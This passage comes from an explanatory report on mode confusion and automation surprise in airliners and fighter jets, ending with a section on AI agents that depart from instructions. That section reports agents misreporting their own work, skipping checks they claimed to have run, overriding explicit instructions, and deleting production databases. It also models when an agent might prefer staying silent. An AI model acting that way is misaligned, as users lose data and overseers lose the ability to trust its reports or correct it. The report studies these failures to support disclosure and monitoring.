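| The same input in the same mode always has the same effect | 8 | 8 |
| The mode never changes without an input from the driver | 24 | 18 |

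Byrnes and Sturton traced the dangerous violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, if the car in front slows at the moment the driver presses cancel, the standard does not specify whether the system should follow that car or go to standby. A driver who believes the system is following will leave the braking to it, but in standby it will not brake. They proposed giving system errors the highest priority, the driver's inputs the next and changes in the surroundings the lowest. For three of the ambiguities, they thought a clearer display would be enough.

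A single ambiguity can produce dozens of violations, so the total of 116 is not a count of separate defects. Some of the mode changes without driver input are also intended, because the system has to switch automatically between holding a speed and following another car. The simulated cars started only 4.5 meters apart, which a car covers in less than a quarter of a second at 72 kilometers an hour. Drivers normally leave more room, so some of the 62 dangerous cases might be harmless in ordinary traffic.

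### Looking beyond the mode logic

A specification can be free of such ambiguities and still lead to an accident if a sensor fails or a company trains its operators badly. In *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, therefore adapted a hazard analysis method that also covers people and organizations. They used the Boeing 777 autopilot as their example.

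The analysts treat the pilot and the autopilot as controllers, each with an internal model of what it controls. They look for inappropriate actions that could result if a model is wrong, trace how missing or misleading feedback could make it wrong, and write requirements to prevent this. For example, they could ask why a pilot might leave the thrust levers at idle after the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed, and consider the manual and the airline's training as possible reasons. No program guarantees that the analysts have considered every sequence, so the results depend more on their knowledge than the results of model checking do.

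### Limits of the method

Analysts cannot observe a pilot's mental model directly, so they must assume one or infer it. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that people learn, forget and sometimes act differently from what they say they believe. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, note that researchers on automated driving often infer mode awareness from appropriate behavior and mode confusion from inappropriate behavior, which can mislead them when a driver does the right thing out of habit.

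Rushby answers that the method looks for bad designs and does not need to reproduce any particular pilot's thinking. If an autopilot contradicts a simple model taken from the training material, it is likely to surprise many pilots. Designers can also vary the model. Rushby suggests leaving out rules that pilots rarely use, since people tend to forget them, or checking an Airbus A320 pilot's mental model against the A340 to learn what conversion training should cover.

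The method does not represent attention. Rushby's model has no clock, so it does not distinguish a tenth of a second from ten minutes. It also has no competing tasks, so the modeled pilot never misses the light while talking to an air traffic controller.

The number of states is another obstacle. Each additional true-or-false variable may double it, so 20 variables allow more than a million states and 30 allow more than a billion. Rushby reports that programs routinely search tens of millions of states, but the detailed model of the wheelchair was still too large, and Bredereke and Lankenau had to reduce its speeds to standing still, slow and fast. Any simplification can remove the detail that would have confused someone. Theorem provers, which derive results by logic instead of visiting every state, can handle larger systems but need more expertise.

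Learned systems pose a more basic problem because they have no written mode logic for engineers to turn into rules. A neural network that detects pedestrians, for example, stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Engineers can still check the conventional software around it, such as the rules for when driver assistance turns on and off, but that check would miss silent failures that involve no mode change.

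## Which warnings, displays and training reduce the problem

A designer can remove a confusing mode change, make it easier to notice or understand, or leave it alone and train pilots to expect it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies in simulators, usually with fewer than 30 pilots. The clearest results are about how to get a pilot's attention.

### Signals by touch and at the edge of vision

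A pilot has to look straight at a mode label to read it, but can feel a vibration while looking at something else. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a 1999 experiment in which Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested this with 21 flight instructors. When the automation changed mode, a third of the instructors got only visual signals, a third got only vibrations from a small device on the wrist, and the rest got both.

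The instructors who had only visual signals noticed 83 percent of the mode changes, while those in the two groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. Vibration also sped up responses by about one second for most events and by about three seconds in one case.

In a second experiment, published in 2001, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested two signals that pilots could notice in their peripheral vision, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that both worked better than the ordinary annunciator, but pilots still missed many changes when they were busy managing the automation. Vibration worked almost perfectly even then. A follow-up study suggested one reason for the difference, which is that people are worse at noticing a visual signal against a moving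 background of similar colors, as on most cockpit displays.

None of these signals made the pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other aircraft. Vibrating the inside or outside of the wrist also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, and pilots misinterpreted only 7 of 168 vibrations. But a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), so a wrist device is better at prompting a pilot to look at the annunciator than at replacing it.

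The instructors knew that detecting mode changes was one of their tasks, so they were probably more alert to them than an airline crew on a routine flight would be. They sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using, and Sarter warned that an aircraft's own vibrations might mask the signal.

Sound and touch can also reduce mode errors in office software. Andrew Monk found in 1986 that playing keystroke sounds that differed by mode reduced mode errors by a third. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* later reported a text-editing experiment in which a visual signal and a foot pedal for changing mode both reduced errors, with the pedal reducing them more. However, a pedal only helps when the user changes the mode, because the user's foot would feel nothing if the software changed it.

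### Putting the mode where pilots already look

The flight mode annunciator sits above the speed, altitude and heading readings that pilots check most often, and a pilot who reads it still has to work out which of those values the automation is controlling. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2020), Li, Horn and colleagues put a green border around each value under automatic control, so that a pilot checking the airspeed would also see whether the automation was holding it.

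Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 flight hours, watched a simulated Boeing 777 approach London's Gatwick airport, once with the borders and once without. They had to call out each mode change and every change of 10 knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude. The mode changes were unusual for that stage of a flight, so the participants were unlikely to anticipate them.

Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without. Six labels changed during the approach, so if the researchers counted each label separately, the borders raised the detection rate from about 58 percent to 80 percent. Participants also rated the task as less mentally demanding with the borders, at 51 out of 100 compared with 58 without.

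Li and colleagues asked participants only to notice that a label had changed, not to explain what it meant. The borders might also help pilots understand a change, because they show what the automation is controlling. On the Asiana flight, the lack of a border around the airspeed could have shown the crew that the autothrottle was not maintaining it. But a missing border is easy to overlook, as the vanished glideslope indicator was in Sarter and Woods's experiment.

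### Labels that describe what the aircraft is doing

Conventional labels name the method of control, so pilots must infer the purpose. On the MD-11, "PITCH" and "IDLE" together meant that the autopilot was controlling speed with pitch while the engines idled. The same pair appeared in more than three situations, including two with quite different purposes.

The annunciator showed two different descent situations almost identically, with only the target speed to tell them apart. In the first, a controller has kept the aircraft high past the point where it should have begun its descent, so the automation descends at close to the maximum speed to get back to the planned path quickly. In the second, the planned path is too steep, so the automation holds the normal descent speed and waits for the path to become shallower.

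Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, labeled the first situation "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED". They tested the new labels with 27 MD-11 pilots on a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle. At eight points they stopped the simulator and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what would happen next. Two of the three groups had studied the vertical guidance system on a laptop for about two hours the night before.

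| Group | Predicted the next annunciations | Identified what the aircraft was doing | Identified the next altitude target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, no extra training | 79% | 60% | 64% |
| Ordinary labels, with training | 86% | 70% | 79% |
| New labels, with training | 91% | 83% | 96% |

The pilots with new labels and training did significantly better than the untrained pilots on all three measures, although they had much less experience on the MD-11 (604 hours on average, compared with 1,672). Training alone did not significantly improve performance.

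Some of the new labels' advantage came from the test itself. Pilots using them had to predict one label instead of two, and the answer sheets used the same wording as the labels. No group had the new labels without the training, so the experiment cannot show how much the labels help on their own. Feary and colleagues also told pilots to leave the flight management system in full control for as long as possible, which avoided the mixtures of programmed and pilot-selected modes that tend to cause more trouble.

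### Showing what comes next

More than two decades later, the newest airliners still had much the same mode displays. Several redesigns had reduced confusion and errors, so Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, blames economics for the lack of change. Airlines save money when pilots can fly several versions of an aircraft with the same qualification, and a new display could put that at risk. It could also make certification less certain and raise training costs.

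Mumaw's alternative is an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. The existing annunciator would stay as it is. Researchers at the University of Iowa and NASA helped build and evaluate a prototype, but this early work does not show that the display would prevent errors in airline service.

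An interpreter display would most help pilots who read a label without realizing what it implies, as some of the 747 pilots apparently did before their missed descent. It might be less helpful to pilots who never look at the label, unless it also attracted their attention.

### Saying mode changes aloud

Many airlines ask pilots to call out mode changes so that both pilots know about them. This costs almost nothing and requires no new equipment. But in 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that the crews relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. According to Li and colleagues, the crews never visually checked almost 40 percent of the mode changes.

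A pilot who has not noticed a change cannot call it out, so call-outs work best for changes that pilots already expect. A colleague who hears the name of the mode may also realize that it is wrong. But the observers on ordinary flights found that even correct call-outs do not always prevent mode confusion.

During an earlier test of the green borders, professional pilots strongly opposed having the aircraft announce its mode changes. Crews already listen to controllers, each other and several warning systems. Li and colleagues cite research by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider in which continuous sounds kept operators informed about one task but interfered with others.

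### Simplifying the rules

A simpler system can help even a pilot who is not looking at the display. Boeing's researchers found that some pilots wrongly assume every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. Designers could announce the exceptions more clearly, or remove them so that the assumption becomes true.

Designers who remove exceptions from an automated system's rules one at a time need to check each change against the rest of the system. Feary and colleagues cite an analysis that found 289 rules for choosing targets and control modes in the MD-11's vertical guidance software. The new display labels summarized the results of those rules but did not eliminate any. In Rushby's much smaller model of the MD-88 autopilot, an indicator light could not prevent an altitude overshoot. Changing the rules could, but the first two repairs exposed new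 problems.

In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams propose a larger change. Automation would compensate for people's weaknesses, such as poor memory and lapses in vigilance, while pilots would do more of the work that requires adaptability and resourcefulness. This would address pilots' loss of skill as well as mode confusion, but it would require redesigning the cockpit, and the economic obstacles Mumaw describes would be even greater.

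### Training pilots to diagnose surprises

Pilots spend much of their training practicing procedures for problems they know are coming. In *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, van Leeuwen (2020) tested whether it would help to have them work out unfamiliar problems instead. Twenty private pilots learned to use a modern autopilot in a moving simulator. They all flew the same scenarios, but ten knew in advance what would happen, while the other ten had to diagnose each problem themselves.

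Both groups then flew a test that included old and new automation surprises. As van Leeuwen had predicted, the pilots who had practiced diagnosis responded somewhat faster to the new ones and kept the highest level of automation in use for longer. The other group did somewhat better with the surprises they had already seen. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The differences were medium-sized, about half a standard deviation, and a test with ten pilots per group has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference that large. Feary and colleagues' training result has the same weakness, with about nine pilots per group. Training may well help, but airlines have little reason from either study to rely on it instead of fixing a confusing display.

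### The costs of announcing more

Making every mode change more noticeable to pilots adds signals that compete with the existing ones. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that a large volume of irrelevant or redundant signals can distract people and hide the important ones. Even a green border could draw a pilot's eyes away from something more urgent that has no border.

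False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects it every time but also sounds by mistake on one flight in 100. Crews will hear about 100 false alarms for each real one, so a pilot who assumes that an alarm is false will nearly always be right.

Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a hospitalized marathon runner, whose resting heart rate can be low enough to keep setting off a bedside alarm. If the monitor also displayed the patient's normal rate, staff could see that the alarm threshold was wrong for that patient. Similarly, showing a cockpit crew the reading that triggered an alert could help them judge whether to believe it.

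Warnings are also hard to time because the automation changes mode most often when altitude and speed are changing, such as during an approach, and crews tend to be busy then. Sarter describes a 1999 study by Daniel McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. When interrupted immediately, people responded promptly but made more mistakes in their original task. When they could choose the moment, they did the original task more accurately but might leave the interruption too long.

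A system can reduce this problem by helping the operator judge urgency. Sarter cites alarms that classify a failure as possible, probable or certain. Under heavy workload, people made better decisions about whether to stop what they were doing with these alarms than with ordinary on-or-off alarms. Sending each kind of message through a different sense can also help, but people are slower to notice a signal that arrives through a sense they don't expect. The vibrating wrist device might therefore work less well than it did in the experiment if it vibrated only once a year.

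### What a useful notice contains

These findings suggest that a notice of an uncommanded mode change should cover what changed, why, what will happen as a result, and how the operator can reverse it. The Turkish Airlines accident near Amsterdam shows why each of these matters. The table gives a hypothetical notice for that crew.

| Information | What the notice could have said | Why the crew needed it |
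|---|---|---|
| What changed | Autothrottle has gone to landing idle | "RETARD" was also the label for a mode that suited the descent |
| Why | Left altimeter reads -8 feet | Their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle used the left altimeter |
| What follows | Autothrottle will not hold 144 knots | The speed looked normal for about 75 seconds |
| How to reverse it | Disconnect autothrottle, then add thrust | The autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle when the first officer let go |

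The software had not detected the altimeter fault, but it could still have shown the pilots the reading it was using. They would have had a good chance of recognizing that the reading was wrong.

Four lines of text are a lot to read during a landing checklist. A designer could put the most urgent fact, that nothing is holding the speed, in the alert itself and show the rest on a nearby screen. Sarter adds that operators may need to know how soon they have to respond and how long the response will take. Sometimes the notice should also discourage operators from undoing what the automation did. If a protection function has lowered the nose to prevent a stall, for example, the pilot needs to know when it is safe to resume the climb.

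### When a system acts first: ground-collision avoidance

A notice doesn't help an operator who is unconscious or has no time to read it. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too intently on a target. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

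Most earlier systems for preventing ground collisions only issued a warning. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that could also take control, fly the aircraft out of danger and return control to the pilot.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When that path meets the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear. The pilot can end the maneuver at any time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*.

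Auto GCAS entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, written around 2020, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver and came to while the system was recovering the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Both organizations helped develop the system, and the count of saves does not include unwanted activations. But an unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning, so at least some of the saves are hard to dispute.

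The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israel's F-16s, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

A conscious pilot will feel a sudden roll and a five-g pull. The F-16's head-up display also gives some notice, with a pair of chevrons that move toward each other as the recovery approaches. However, the aircraft's movement alone does not show whether the pilot or the system is flying. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, an instructor who watched one recovery could not tell whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft.

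Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. But its pilots know about it and can override it directly, and it stops once the danger has passed. It also waits until the last moment because it is designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Recovering earlier would leave more room for error but would interfere with low flying that the pilot had under control. Acting before telling the operator is easiest to justify in cases like this, when waiting for a response would probably be fatal, but few mode changes on an airliner are that urgent.

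### What certification rules require

US and European rules both require an airliner to display its current mode, and both require designers to minimize crew errors. The US rules also require a visual and audible warning when the autopilot disconnects, and a caution when the autothrottle disconnects. Neither alert would have helped the Asiana crew with HOLD mode, because the autothrottle stayed connected.

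A broader rule, which Europe adopted in 2007 and the United States in 2013, requires equipment to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew, and to let them intervene. Separate alerting rules require warnings and cautions to reach pilots through at least two senses, and require designers to limit false and nuisance alerts. An ordinary mode change does not count as a warning or caution, so a new label on the annunciator can be enough. No rule requires the label to explain why the mode changed or how to reverse it.

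The 737 MAX accidents led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed, including how the system can fail. The FAA must also make sure that the flight manuals describe the system and explain what to do if it malfunctions, so a manufacturer could no longer leave out a system like MCAS on the grounds that pilots would rarely encounter it.

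The act also required airliners certified from December 2022 onward to have a modern alerting system that helps crews prioritize warnings. That month, Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must fit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly within three years after the 737-10's certification.

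In 2024, the FAA also tightened its rules on hidden failures, which neither pilots nor mechanics would notice in normal operation. Designers must eliminate significant ones where practical and otherwise limit how long they can go undetected. Europe had already adopted a similar rule. Such rules generally apply to new designs, so many aircraft flying in 2026 do not have to meet them.

The requirement to describe systems in flight manuals covers only those that help control the aircraft or change its path or speed. The load reduction device in the MAX's engines does neither, so a manufacturer could probably still leave it out, even though its activation can fill the cockpit with smoke.

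## What the findings imply for AI agents that depart from instructions

US certification rules require an airliner to show its crew when the autopilot reverts to another mode, even if the new mode is safer. AI agents raise a similar issue. These programs use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files, running commands or sending email. An agent may find a better method than the one its user asked for and use it instead. If the agent does not report the change, it can cause trouble even when the new method is better.

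### How a good departure can cause harm

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to delete every incomplete record from a survey. The agent finds that most of these records come from older people, so deleting them would distort the results. It estimates the missing answers instead and reports only that the data are ready.

Even if the agent's method is better, the researcher still believes the incomplete records are gone. She says so in a paper, asks a colleague to delete the incomplete records from a second survey to match, and tells the agent to combine the two surveys. These steps would have been right if the first survey's incomplete records had been deleted, but the combined data include all the older people from one survey and leave out many from the other.

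Her steps have the same structure as a mode error. The harm comes from her later instructions, so a better choice by the agent would not have prevented it. MCAS was dangerous because it acted on false data, but this agent made no mistake about the survey.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose an agent's departure from its instructions is worth 100 units. The user then makes ten decisions, each with a 5 percent chance of clashing with what the agent did, and each clash takes away 50 units. If the agent says nothing, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 50 = 25 units, which leaves 75. If it tells the user, there are no clashes, and the only loss is 2 units for the time the user spends reading the message, which leaves 98.

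The benefit of the departure is the same whether or not the agent tells the user, so it cancels out of the comparison. Telling is better because 2 is less than 25, and that would still be true if the departure were worth 1,000. Whether the agent should tell the user therefore does not depend on its good intentions or good results.

The 75 is an average. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of the ten decisions clashes with the departure, in which case silence does no harm. A developer who looked at a few typical tasks might therefore see nothing wrong with the silence.

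Some departures are too minor to report. With these figures, reporting a departure is not worthwhile if each decision has less than a 0.4 percent chance of a clash. An agent that reported every trivial change would also create the same problem as a cockpit with too many alarms.

### When the user might undo a good departure

The main objection to telling the user about a good departure is that they may reverse it. The researcher might distrust estimated answers and insist on deleting the records. If a reversal loses the full 100 and has probability p, the expected value of telling the user is 98 − 100p, so silence is better when p is more than 23 percent.

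| Assumption | Silence leaves | Telling leaves | Silence is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 75 | 98 − 100p | 23% |
| The first clash reveals the departure and prevents the rest | 80 | 98 − 100p | 18% |
| The departure is worth 1,000 | 975 | 998 − 1,000p | 2.3% |
| One departure in ten is bad and loses 100, and users reverse all the bad ones | 55 | 88 − 90p | 37% |
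| The same, but users reverse only half the bad ones | 55 | 83 − 90p | 31% |

In the last two rows, p is the chance that the user reverses a good departure. The third row is a problem for the view that an agent should always tell the user when it departs from instructions. If the user might reverse the departure, its value no longer cancels out, so the case for silence looks stronger when the agent believes its departure is more valuable.

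However, the user may know things the agent does not. The researcher's funder may require her to delete incomplete records, or she may have promised a partner that she would. A reversal that looks like a mistake to the agent could then be correct. The departure may also be wrong, and telling the user about it gives them a chance to catch the error. Even if only one departure in ten is bad, the threshold rises from 23 percent to between 31 and 37 percent.

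The agent would also have to estimate the value of its departure and the chance that the user will wrongly reject it. If it overrates its own judgment, both estimates will be too high, which favors silence. A user who discovers that an agent keeps quiet whenever it expects disagreement has reason to check all its work, and the calculation omits that extra checking.

### Automation surprise in research on AI agents

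Researchers have begun to apply the aviation concepts to AI. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) treated automation surprise, mode confusion and the MCAS accidents as examples of "human-AI conflict", in which a person and an automated system differ in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. Wen proposed formulas for measuring these differences but had no data on agents.

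*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) came closer to testing a well-meant departure from instructions. In the study, 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send email. When the students asked for a two-day schedule, the agent produced one and also saved it as a file, but it didn't tell some of them about the file. The students rated the task 4.3 out of 5 for success, though eight expressed surprise at the file.

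Pochampally and colleagues attribute the students' discomfort to the agent's failure to disclose the file, rather than to the file itself. This is plausible, since one student complained that the agent had not mentioned it. But another found it scary that the agent changed files without permission, and a message afterward would not have fixed that. No group used an agent that announced the file, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

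The students reacted more strongly when the agent sent an email to a professor without showing them the draft. All 20 identified the missing confirmation step as a risk. But the task was to draft and send an email, so sending it did not depart from the instructions. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users understand what the agent did and think it did the task well, but wish it had asked first. They distinguish it from automation surprise, in which users do not understand what the system did or why.

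The experiment measured trust and regret, not whether students made mistakes later because they did not know about the file. The other agent studies discussed here did not measure such harm from well-meant departures either. The claim that silence leads to later clashes therefore rests on the argument above and on evidence from aviation.

*Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in the workplace, also compares the models' unpredictability to automation surprises. It reports that the models still surprised users after repeated use. Pilots with more flight hours were likewise no better at explaining the automation's behavior, though pilots can at least learn rules that stay the same from one flight to the next.

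### Changes made by the provider

An agent's behavior can also change between tasks if its provider updates the model or its settings. The 737-300 pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed at one airline had a similar problem with three versions of the flight management software.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 695 incidents from two public databases. In one incident, ChatGPT began addressing users by first names they had never given it. Some of these users had turned off its memory and personalization. Wang and colleagues classify this as behavior that drifted over repeated use. They do not say that the provider had changed the model without notice, so the incident shows only what such a change could look like to a user.

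An unannounced update to an agent would resemble a function the operator was never told about. The agent may have no record of how its previous version behaved, so the provider would have to tell the operator what changed. However, an agent that changes course during a task could report the change itself.

### Changes of course during a task

Users often complain about such changes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to do a task as the user expected. In 11.5 percent of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. One user complained, in paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

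In another 10.3 percent, the agent misreported its own actions. One agent reported updating 15 files when it had not properly updated one of them. People choose what to post, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no relation between how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it.

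*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that could easily have been well meant. Sun and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, a fallback that ran after a failure changed the random numbers assigned to each problem in an experiment. A researcher who did not know this might credit a new method with an improvement that came from the random numbers. Codex disclosed the change only after Sun and colleagues added a tool that made it review its work, and the original randomization was then restored. The five cases illustrate what the tool can do but cannot show how often agents fail to disclose such changes.

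*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a more serious pattern in agents that do part of a task for another agent. The agent makes a plan that includes checking its results, skips the checks, and then reports that it did them.

Telling the user afterward does not always undo the harm. Wang and colleagues include a case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, then admitted it. The admission could prevent later decisions based on a database that no longer existed, but it could not prevent the loss.

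The largest count comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who examined 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample to be genuine. An episode could involve several problems:

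- In 10.2 percent, the agent did more than the developer had asked.
- In 22.6 percent, it misreported its own work. In more than a quarter of these, or about 1,000 episodes, it had also broken an explicit instruction.
- In 2.4 percent, one of the agent's default habits, such as a standard good practice, overrode an explicit instruction. For example, agents added checks to data that the developer had already validated.

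The last group is probably the closest to well-meant departures. About 90 percent of all the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer noticed it and objected, so their data would not include an undisclosed departure that nobody discovered, just as pilots cannot report a misunderstanding they never recognize.

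Objections per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of objections involving inaccurate self-reports rose. Agents seem to have improved at the work faster than at reporting on it, although changes in how people used them could also have affected both trends.

### Agents have no fixed list of modes

Designers can label every mode of an airliner because the set of modes is fixed. An AI agent can depart from its instructions in ways nobody listed in advance, so designers cannot label every departure beforehand or check every state the way Rushby did with his model of an autopilot.

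Wang and colleagues note that research on mode errors dealt with trained operators of automation with fixed functions. Users of AI agents are often untrained and make open-ended requests in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues also contrast a display that a pilot can reread with an action that an agent has already taken. This second difference is less convincing, because autopilots act too. The Asiana and Turkish Airlines crews could reread their displays, but by the time they understood the problem, they could not recover the speed and height they had lost.

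Agents have some states that resemble modes. A user can often choose whether an agent works alone or asks for approval, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on this choice. In one case collected by Mittal and colleagues, a user wanted only advice, but the agent started rewriting the document. A product could use a fixed label to show whether an agent is advising or acting, much as an airliner displays its autopilot mode.

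For other departures, the agent's instructions or approved plan could replace the list of modes. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays emphasize changes from an established baseline. If the plan is the baseline, the agent would only need to show where its actions differ from it, without naming what it is doing. This would work less well when the instructions are vague, because the user and the agent might disagree about what counts as a departure.

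### An explanation in words can be wrong

A language model can explain what changed, why, what will happen as a result and how to reverse it, and can answer the user's questions, whereas an autopilot that displays "RETARD" cannot explain why. This could help with many of the cases in which pilots read a label correctly but did not know what it implied.

But a mode label normally reflects the state of the software that controls the aircraft, whereas an agent's explanation is text generated by the model and may not match what the agent did. The "RETARD" label on the Turkish Airlines flight was ambiguous but true. A false report can be worse than no report, because a user who reads that the agent has checked its results has less reason to check them.

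The software around an agent can automatically record its commands and file changes, without relying on the agent's account. After an agent exceeded its task, one user surveyed by Mittal and colleagues began reviewing the file changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. But such records are often long and do not show which changes matter to the user's request. Woods and Sarter would say these records have low observability.

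Another AI model could search the records for important departures. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 100 real coding sessions, showing them only the part of each session before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions when they worked from the original records, and in 37 to 61 percent when software organized the records first. Newer models may do better, but a monitor with these results would leave many departures for the user to find.

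### Users may be away for hours

Pilots who miss a mode label can still notice that the aircraft has stopped descending, but someone who gives an agent a long task may see nothing until the task is finished. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, users expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. However, they were rating written scenarios, and users who had never noticed a failure would say they had not experienced it.

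Long tasks are also harder to review afterward. For three of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, the average rate of finding relevant evidence fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of the records to 42 percent in the longest third.

A vibration or flashing border is not much use to someone who has left the room, so the notice has to remain until the user returns, unlike the one-second beep on the Royal Majesty. It doesn't always have to arrive immediately, because a user who is away makes no new decisions about the task. It can wait until just before the next decision that depends on it. If it arrives after five of the ten decisions in the illustrative sum, it prevents only half the expected clashes, and telling the user leaves 85.5 instead of 98.

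Waiting does not work if other people use the agent's results in the meantime, or if the action is irreversible. Wang and colleagues describe another incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a user watching the screen would have had little chance of stopping it, so the agent would have had to ask first.

An agent that asked before every action would be much less useful. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Woods and Sarter criticized automation that forces people either to let it do the whole job or to take over completely. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that users of agents need controls between full delegation and doing everything by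 hand.

### Which findings about annunciations still apply

The best-supported parallel is that people often miss a problem when the result looks normal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39 percent). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

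Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. These signals seem to have mattered a great deal, as they did in the cockpit experiments. But Dissanayake and colleagues tested defective code, not code that departed from instructions. A departure that produced a good result might be even harder to notice, because a user who tested the result would find that it worked.

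Expectation may work similarly. Participants found half of the hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that seeing a failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. But the second figure comes from only six participants, and across all tasks, people found about 40 percent of hidden defects both before and after a visible failure.

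A signal presumably also has to be accurate, whether it comes from an autopilot or an agent. The indicator light in Rushby's model helped the forgetful pilot only because it always matched the autopilot's state. Agents misreport what they have done often enough that a notice should include evidence the user can check, such as a list of changed files.

Other conclusions are still conjecture. The *Hedwig* survey shows that many users prefer fewer interruptions, but it does not show that fewer interruptions help them catch more departures. These studies also do not test whether a notice explaining what changed, why, the consequences and how to reverse it would prevent later mistakes. Pilots sometimes looked at a mode label and did nothing, and users could respond the same way to a clearly written notice.

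An experiment could test this directly. Two groups would use the same agent, which would make the same useful departure from instructions for everyone but report it to only one group. Researchers could then measure how often later decisions clashed with the departure in each group, and how often people reversed it after being told. The clash rate in the group that was not told would replace the invented 5 percent figure in the illustrative sum. The reversal rate would give an estimate of p, which was unknown in that sum.
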